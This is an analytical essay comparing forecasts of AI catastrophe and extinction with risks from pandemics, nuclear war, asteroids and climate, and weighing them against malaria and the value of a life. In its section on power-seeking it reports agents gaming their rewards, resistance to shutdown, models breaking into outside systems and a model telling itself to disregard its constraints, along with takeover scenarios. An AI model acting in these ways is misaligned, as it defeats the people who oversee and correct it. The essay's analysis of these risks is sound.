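The 2022 estimates predate ChatGPT, and some of the beliefs behind them are now out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance, and experts an 8.6 percent chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

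The estimates from LEAP's experts depend on how far AI advances. If AI remains a capable assistant, their median estimate of the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the estimate is 10 percent. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would arrive at 6 percent. Even the 10 percent is a little below the 12 percent that AI specialists gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. That is weak evidence that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited its 2022 experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and such people may already have been more worried than most.

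The shorter-term forecasts can be compared with the warnings of September 2026. In the rapid scenario, the median LEAP expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 5 percent by 2050. Extinction counts as a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than catastrophe overall. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" chance that everyone dies by 2036 is therefore more than twice the median expert's figure for any AI catastrophe by 2050, even assuming fast AI progress.

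LEAP also has the best current comparison of AI with other catastrophic risks. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30 percent in the slow one. In the slow scenario, AI's risk is 2 percent, which implies a total of nearly 7 percent and leaves nearly 5 percentage points for other causes. In the rapid scenario, AI's risk is 10 percent, which implies a total of 15 percent and leaves 5 points. This is only a rough reconstruction, because medians do not strictly add up. On these figures, the risk from other causes is about the same in both scenarios, and a 5 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity is too large to treat as a rounding error beside AI's 10 percent.

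Some of the experts would reject the subtraction. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine, while others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. A pandemic that someone creates with AI's help is again hard to classify. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to synthesize influenza. This measures what AI adds to another hazard without anyone having to decide which of the two to blame.

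### A 10 percent chance of what?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for AI in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey with several anonymous rounds in which people read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, and 16.6 percent for the effects of competition between developers. With practical safeguards in place, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

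These figures cannot go in the table because they are based on a different definition of "catastrophic." An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, which is about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold. It also qualified, even without deaths, if it caused a financial loss of more than $100 billion or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, or about $105 billion over five years at that rate. AI is responsible for only part of that crime, and an expert might have pictured a single huge loss instead of an accumulation. But an expert who gave online fraud a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could have been thinking only of financial losses.

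Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equally bad. A permanent dictatorship, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also describe the percentages as averages of what experts believe and 10 percent as a convenient cutoff, and note that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The 24 probabilities cannot be added together, because a bioweapon made with AI's help could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

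LEAP used the same damage threshold but a much lower death toll. Its median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and its median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both answers are compatible with a low estimate for extinction.

In their introduction, Saeri and colleagues also attribute one group's estimate to forecasters in general. They write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, which was the median for the 29 AI specialists. The 88 superforecasters in the same tournament put it at 0.38 percent.

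### What the figures for other hazards rest on

Asteroids have the most direct evidence. Craters and rock layers record past impacts, and telescopes can find the objects that might cause the next one. An asteroid roughly 10 kilometres across struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago, and most species died out. If something of that size arrives about once in 100 million years, the chance in any century is one in a million, the same as Ord's figure. Estimating the risk of extinction still requires a judgement about whether people, who can store food and build shelters, would survive such an impact. The superforecasters had no separate question on asteroids, but they put the chance of extinction by 2100 from all such natural hazards together at 0.0043 percent, or about 1 in 23,000.

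For pandemics, forecasters could start from past outbreaks. The teams in the tournament most often put the historical rate at 0.3 to 0.35 percent a year for a disease that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Over the 78 years to 2100 that works out at a chance of 21 to 24 percent, as this formula shows for the lower rate:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^78 ≈ 0.21

The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was only 3.63 percent, and the biorisk experts' was 8.14 percent. Both groups had adjusted the historical rate sharply downward, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics, such as smallpox in the Americas, struck populations with no previous exposure, and that few such populations remain in a connected world. But people also travel more and are older on average, which raises the risk. How far to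 lower the historical rate is a matter of opinion, and the record itself becomes unreliable a few centuries back.

Forecasters have almost no historical record from which to estimate the risk of engineered pathogens. Williams reports that they could point to Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War and to a few earlier cases, but none of these came close to killing a tenth of humanity. Their estimates depend instead on how hard it is to make a virus that is both deadly and contagious, and on who would want one. Many forecasters doubted that states would, because a virus cannot be aimed at an enemy the way a missile can.

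Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of the tournament's threshold, so nuclear forecasters had a 77-year record with no catastrophes. Some of them used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in *n* years, one can be about 95 percent confident that its yearly probability is below 3/*n*. For 77 years, that gives a ceiling of 3.9 percent a year. At that rate a catastrophe by 2100 would be about 95 percent likely, so the record alone does not rule out a very high risk.

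A second way to estimate the probability of nuclear war is to count near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guess how likely each was to end in war. Suppose, hypothetically, that there were ten. If each had a 1 percent chance of escalating, the chance of at least one war over the whole period was about 10 percent; if each had a 5 percent chance, it was about 40 percent. Historians can debate which incidents to count, but nobody can observe how close any of them came to war, and some may still be secret.

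A nuclear war would also have to kill on an enormous scale, and forecasters relied on models of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. The results vary with the number, type and location of the explosions and with the season, and modellers have to use volcanic eruptions as a stand-in for burning cities. Some forecasters thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. The Forecasting Research Institute names this as a major source of disagreement. It would help explain why experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance that a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 (4.5 and 4 percent) but differed by a factor of seven on the chance of extinction.

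Climate change, unlike nuclear war, is already under way, and only its severity is in doubt. Climate models calculate how much the planet will warm for a given quantity of greenhouse gas, and they can be checked against the warming so far, but they do not predict how much people will emit. The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about removing carbon dioxide from the air. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.6 million. Estimating how many people a given temperature rise would kill is less certain still, because the number depends on harvests, migration and war. Hadshar's table comparing the tournament's risks does not include climate change, so there is no superforecaster ranking for it there. Ord's estimate for climate change is 1 in 1,000, the same as for nuclear war. A ranking by deaths short of extinction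 might look quite different.

### An official assessment without a ranking by probability

The US Congress required a similar comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and RAND (2024) carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. It covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The law's definitions, reproduced in AEI's *Global Existential Risks*, differ from Ord's. The law defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction, so a permanent dictatorship would not qualify. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm or set back civilization across the world, with no minimum number of deaths.

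RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* gives likelihoods only where its researchers thought an estimate feasible, and includes a section on why they did not focus on probabilities. Its main diagram compares the hazards using ovals of different sizes and positions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reprints the diagram with a caption explaining that the placement is qualitative. RAND did not calculate how many times more dangerous one hazard is than another, so its assessment does not support claims such as AI being five times as dangerous as nuclear war.

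RAND was more definite about the direction of change, judging that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the following decade. It did not expect supervolcanoes, asteroids or comets to contribute to the rise. A long geological record is a good guide to those hazards because their frequency hardly changes from century to century. AI has no comparable record, and the systems that most worry forecasters do not yet exist.

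## Judging how far the AI probabilities can be trusted

There are three main ways to estimate a probability. An insurer counts how often similar drivers have crashed. An engineer uses a model to work out how a bridge could fail and how likely each step is. Where neither method is possible, experts give their judgement. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, so the estimates have to come from models and judgement. The models are chains of steps, such as "somebody builds superintelligence" and "its makers lose control of it", and the probability of each step is usually a judgement too. Grey and Segerie note that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

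### The case against using the estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that governments should not act on these numbers. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to companies, but they are concerned about the legitimacy of basing government policy on it. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download, some people lose out, and the government owes them a better explanation than a bare percentage.

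Counting, the first of the three methods Narayanan and Kapoor examine, requires a reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to the one in question. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

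Models can estimate asteroid risk because an impact is purely physical. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power a human-level system would need, which assumes that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumption weak, and even a correct estimate would provide no information about loss of control.

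That leaves judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. An ordinary person could have thought of most of the reasons the participants wrote down, such as that an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

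People often trust a forecaster who cannot explain her reasoning if she has usually been right. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly on this ground, since they let others track who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that scoring rules barely penalize overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster got the better score.

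Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect such an overestimate in practice. The number of questions needed is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different ones, so luck obscures the difference between them. If they answered the same questions, as people do in a tournament, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates rare events in general, but not who exaggerates the risk of AI catastrophe, because there aren't a thousand similar events to ask about.

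Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some may also state a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might underestimate the risk for other reasons, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That rule is reasonable for making laws, but it is less useful to someone deciding between AI safety and bednets, who loses out whether the estimate is too high or too low.

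Another difficulty, raised by a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that AI risk has no baseline to measure against. For an asteroid, one can ask how likely a collision is if nobody acts, and then how much a deflection mission would help. But companies make AI systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them, so it is hard to say what the risk would be "without safety work" or how much that work reduces it.

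### Deciding without a number anyone trusts

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, responded to the warnings of September 2026 by telling The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by wishes. The newspaper compared a 2023 estimate by nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, with the superforecasters' estimate of a 2.1 percent chance that one would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Véliz said predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

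The spread means that some of the forecasters must be badly wrong, though part of it comes from the different dates and death tolls. Some may still be closer than others, and Véliz herself says the superforecasters probably are. She also argues that the forecasts do harm, because frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety. That is a reason to be careful about publicising a forecast, whether or not it is right.

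Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo, compared the Anthropic and OpenAI employees' estimates to late-night talk in a student dormitory. He wrote that they were assigning probabilities where "you simply have no ability or framework" to do so. He accepted that extinction might be "a very real risk", but would rather discuss dangers that people can picture, such as a rogue AI that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks everyone else out. Engineers can examine that danger step by step, but knowing the odds of a blackout does not help decide how much to spend on preventing something worse.

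Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. Hubinger's forecast does badly on this test. If everyone is still alive in 2036, his "more than 10 percent" will not have been refuted, because it allowed for survival. A forecast of 1 percent would have given survival a 99 percent chance, compared with at most 90 percent under Hubinger's, so ten years without a disaster would only slightly favour the lower forecast. The claim that the risk is negligible is just as hard to refute in advance. But many of the steps that could lead to extinction can be tested, such as whether an AI can guide a novice through making a virus or will resist being switched off.

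The main reply to all three critics is that people have to act anyway, and their actions imply something about the probability. Suppose a $1 billion safety measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. At GiveWell's 2015 figure of $2,300 a life, the same money spent on bednets would save about 435,000 people. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the safety measure saves more lives on average if the extinction risk is above about 0.05 percent. Someone who refuses to name a probability and buys the bednets is acting as if the risk were lower than that or the measure would not work.

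The same example shows when an unreliable estimate is good enough. The tournament's median estimates for extinction, 0.38 percent from superforecasters and 3 percent from AI experts, are both well above the 0.05 percent threshold, so the two groups could agree to buy the measure despite their different estimates. If the measure cost $100 billion, the threshold would rise to about 5.4 percent and both groups should refuse. At $20 billion it would be about 1.1 percent, which falls between the two medians, so the choice would depend on which group's estimate is more accurate. Some people would reject the measure at any of these prices, since a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, but the medians don't show this.

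Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against measures that demand large sacrifices, such as halting AI development, because the threshold for justifying them is high and the estimates fall on both sides of it. The objection matters much less for measures that demand little, and the two writers themselves want governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Another commenter on their essay asked why policies should not also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a rough number in mind. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a cutoff of around 0.015 percent.

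### Multiplying the ways humanity could survive

Some philosophers have tried to replace the single guess with a calculation. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might escape destruction, which they call survival stories:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
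3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy humanity.

Humanity perishes only if all four stories fail. The chance of that is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. With an even chance at each stage, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. The table gives other examples, and the percentage under each story is the chance that it succeeds if those before it have failed.

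| Type of forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

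Cappelen and colleagues conclude that modest disagreements about the chance of each story become huge disagreements about the chance of destruction. Their pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times their strong optimist's. (They mistakenly call this a difference in the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three.) They also conclude that even moderate changes matter. Raising each story's chance from 50 to 60 percent cuts the chance of destruction to 2.6 percent, and lowering it to 40 percent raises the chance of destruction to 13 percent. For someone who gives each story a chance between 5 and 25 percent, they put the chance of destruction at 24 to 81 percent, but the lower end should be about 32 percent.

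Their other conclusion is that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must still give alignment or oversight a 75 percent chance of working if neither plateau happens, just to keep the total down to 5 percent. They think this is a lot to ask because each survival story faces a serious obstacle. AI is attracting a great deal of money and talent, a ban would need worldwide agreement, AI systems may compete with people for resources, and safety tools depend on fallible people and switches. Sceptics of AI risk usually attack the stories of destruction as speculative, but under this method they must also defend a story of survival that may be just as speculative. Still, 75 percent is not an extreme level of confidence, and a sceptic who has it can accept the method and arrive at a lower figure.

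Cappelen and colleagues' total also covers much more than most estimates of extinction. It spans a few thousand years, and it counts a drastic, lasting fall in population or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives as destruction. The long period gives oversight many more chances to fail. If safety measures had a 0.1 percent chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 7 percent by 2100 but 95 percent over 3,000 years. Their 6.25 percent is therefore not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, which answers a different question.

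The result also depends on how the future is divided up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its formula from the steps towards disaster:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that somebody develops AI powerful enough to transform the economy, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. The last two probabilities are the chance that the AI is badly aligned and the chance that, if it is well aligned, people still cannot correct it. If every step has an even chance, the formula gives 18.75 percent, three times the figure from the survival stories. The total depends on how many steps the analyst happened to list, so using even odds to express ignorance is not a neutral choice.

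Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that the survival-story method tends to give too high a probability of catastrophe because people miss some of the ways to survive. For example, there might be many superhuman AIs, none aligned with human goals, that stop one another from taking control. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, but an analyst who is thinking about human inspectors will probably miss it. Listing ways to be destroyed tends to give too low a probability, because people miss some of those too. Dung therefore treats the estimate from survival stories as an upper limit and the estimate from destruction stories as a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

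The upper limit is not secure, however. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that humanity could be lost even if AI reached a technical plateau, as in the first survival story. Ordinary AI spread through banks, armies and governments could gradually weaken them until a shock brought them down together, much as banks ran down their cash reserves before the financial crisis. Gradual danger also complicates the use of thresholds, because each new system's benefits may justify the small risk it adds, even though the benefits of the whole series would not justify the total risk.

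*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry for a forecasting prize, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but its main argument is that an average misleads when it comes from multiplying steps that are each uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose someone thinks each of the four survival stories is equally likely to have a 10 or a 90 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. The average risk is again 6.25 percent. But in 11 of the 16 possible combinations the true risk is below 1 percent, and about two thirds of the average comes from the one combination in which all four stories are likely to fail. This person should expect to be living in a fairly safe world. If she ranks her options by expected value, though, she should still use 6.25 percent, because the small chance of a very dangerous world is what she would be trying to guard against.

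### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer describes how his team at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try.

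They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Even detonations over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team also considered climate change an unlikely route to extinction.

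Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require a disease to kill about 99.99994 percent of people. But Vermeer's team thought that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that was nearly 100 percent lethal, and that an AI could help spread it. His hypothesis therefore did not fully hold, and he describes extinction by AI as very hard but not impossible.

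Other specialists stress the practical obstacles. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. He said designs for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and supply controls still stop most people from making them. Khlaaf added that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI development scenarios, replied that a clever enough AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus for it.

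The most serious challenge to Vermeer's approach is that it starts too late. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the important event is the loss of control. Once an AI ruled, it could kill people with simple technology, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would not need to hurry. Even if some people survived a nuclear war or plague, humanity might not recover, because the AI could hunt them down. Similarly, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he fears an AI that can start from almost nothing and build its own weapons, in which case the number of warheads in human hands would not matter.

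These replies show that Vermeer's analysis cannot rule extinction out, but they assume an AI that has already won or that can invent weapons nobody can describe. Xing called such appeals "handwaving" that is no basis for legislation. The analysis is best used for one part of the estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which gives no number, sets out the parts:

existential risk = (chance of an AI catastrophe × chance that it leads to an existential outcome) + chance of an existential outcome without that catastrophe

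Vermeer's findings are a reason to lower the second factor for a nuclear war, and a much weaker reason to lower it for an engineered plague. They do not affect the final term, which includes a gradual and permanent loss of control without any sudden disaster.

### Whether an AI would seek power

Vermeer left open whether an AI would want to harm people. Many who think the risk is high argue that it would, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AI that wants to cure cancer or make paper clips can do more towards its goal with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of the idea do not establish enough to show that a catastrophe is likely.

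Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk needs the third claim, which does not follow from the other two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

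A common argument for bridging the gap is that developers will give AI the wrong goals by accident. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts these cases but notes that they involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

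In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove the point mathematically. They showed, for a class of simplified decision problems, that options which keep more future states open are best under most ways of distributing rewards. Being switched off leads to a single state with no further options. If an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are shuffled among them, shutdown is the best outcome only one time in four. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

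Thorstad objects that an agent can resist shutdown without wanting to rule, and that "power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be to help people. He also suggests replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never leave. The theorem would then imply that the agent tends to go to Dreamland. Either this is an easy fix for the danger, or a clever agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. We can also learn little from the shuffling about agents whose values come from training. Thorstad points out that having many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her does not make him likely to harm her.

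These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast, but they weaken the informal argument less. A model can give the right answer when someone asks about tumours and still act differently when working alone on a hard task, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with hostile goals would have a reason to hide them. By September 2026 there was more relevant evidence than a conversation with GPT-4o. AI companies were investigating models that had broken into outside systems, and Scripps News reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had told itself to "disregard its normal constraints". These incidents show that a model can understand a rule and still break it, though none came close to an attempt to rule the world.

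The worry may also hold without a "wide range" of dangerous agents. If companies ran 1,000 powerful systems and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of seeking control of humanity, the chance that at least one would is about 63 percent. Systems trained in similar ways would not be independent, which lowers the figure. The other systems might also stop the one that tried, as in Dung's example. In Soares's version of the worry, the AI doesn't have to want to rule. He expects an escaped AI to make the world unlivable for people if it has any goal that more computers would serve and does not care about people. Thorstad's case is strongest against the assumption that the AI would not care about people, since developers train their systems on human values and do not pick their goals at random.

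Thorstad gives no probability, and weakening an argument for a high number does not show that the number is low. His paper bears mainly on the alignment stage of the survival-story calculation. If he persuaded a moderate optimist to raise the alignment story's chance from 50 to 90 percent, the total risk would fall from 6.25 to 1.25 percent, and AI's expected toll would fall by four fifths. He suggests that doubts of this kind make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

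### Why the forecasters did not converge

The 2022 tournament paid people to persuade one another, yet Narayanan and Kapoor quote its report as finding that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. Such differences would also explain why participants who gave higher estimates for one hazard tended to give higher estimates for others.

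Narayanan and Kapoor interpret the stalemate as a sign that participants had little evidence to argue over and so kept their original beliefs. The arithmetic of updating supports this interpretation. A piece of evidence that moved a reasonable person from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the AI experts' 3 percent would have to be about eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. Few observations are that informative. For example, both sides might expect a model to cheat on a test whether or not AI eventually causes extinction.

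Short-term forecasts offer another way to compare the groups, but the results so far are mixed. The experts came closer on the Mathematical Olympiad, and the superforecasters came closer on carbon removal. The mathematics result is a reason to discount superforecasters who gave a low estimate because they expected AI to progress slowly. It is a much weaker reason to discount those who expected powerful AI but thought people would keep control of it. Most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do, which a mathematics competition does not test.

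## Weighing the loss when only people alive today count

If the superforecasters of 2022 were right that AI has a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, its expected yearly death toll among people alive today is similar to malaria's, though smaller. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, that chance amounts to about 32 million expected deaths, or about 430,000 a year over the 74 years from 2026. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's *World malaria report 2025*.

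The table repeats the sum for higher estimates. The totals are simple arithmetic on other people's probabilities, not published forecasts.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Average per year | Malaria deaths as a share of AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters' median) | 32 million | 0.43 million | 143% |
| 3% by 2100 (AI specialists' median) | 249 million | 3.4 million | 18% |
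| 10% within ten years (Hubinger's minimum) | 830 million | 83 million | 0.7% |
| 30% within five years | 2.5 billion | 498 million | 0.1% |

On the AI specialists' estimate, malaria is clearly the smaller problem, but it is far too big to leave out. On Hubinger's estimate, it is nearly a rounding error, though 0.7 percent still rounds up to 1. The figure would round to zero if the ten-year risk were above about 15 percent. The last row is an example from Gowers, who does not hold that view but says it is not extreme in some circles. If only living people count, the "rounding error" claim holds for the highest estimates and fails for the lowest. Malaria is also just one of the diseases of poverty, so the claim would need an even higher AI estimate to cover poverty as a whole.

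The calculations assume a constant population. Many people now alive will have died of other causes by 2100, so counting only today's people would lower the figures in the first two rows. The calculations also don't use discounting, which gives later losses less weight. Discounting would make no difference to the comparison if the AI risk were the same every year, because malaria's deaths fall in the same years, but it would give AI more relative weight if the danger came early. Including illness as well as deaths would increase malaria's toll, since WHO estimates that there were 282 million cases in 2024.

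### What governments pay to prevent a death

Comparing death tolls does not show how much anyone should spend to prevent them. Governments often decide that using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent, on average, one death among them. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists estimate such amounts by asking people or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs and how much they spend on bike helmets.

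The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. These figures are based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. The method becomes less reliable as the risk grows, because most people couldn't pay $11.8 million to escape certain death, or even $118,000 to escape a 1 percent chance of it.

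An older dispute concerns how to value a life when the risk of losing it is very small. In a book on catastrophes, the judge Richard Posner adjusted the value for tiny probabilities, because what people will pay to avoid a risk is not proportional to its probability. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, rejects the adjustment, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely its loss. The article multiplies a standard value of $5 million per life by the number of people on Earth. For 8.3 billion people the product is about $41.5 quadrillion, so lowering the risk of extinction by even a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth about $415 billion.

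### The case for spending without future generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the standard method to argue that the US government spends far too little on preventing catastrophes. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They want an argument that even voters who care little about distant generations could accept.

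They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. (Ord's 0.1 percent for nuclear war is his estimate of existential catastrophe, a much rarer result.) If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk is constant, it would then be about 1.85 percent per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

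Shulman and Thornley then list measures against all three dangers, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is worked out in four steps:

1. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points lowers each person's chance of death by about 0.055 points.
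2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit is greater than the cost even though every choice in the calculation is cautious. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, a share worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and at the main official value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, its benefits would be more than twenty times the costs.

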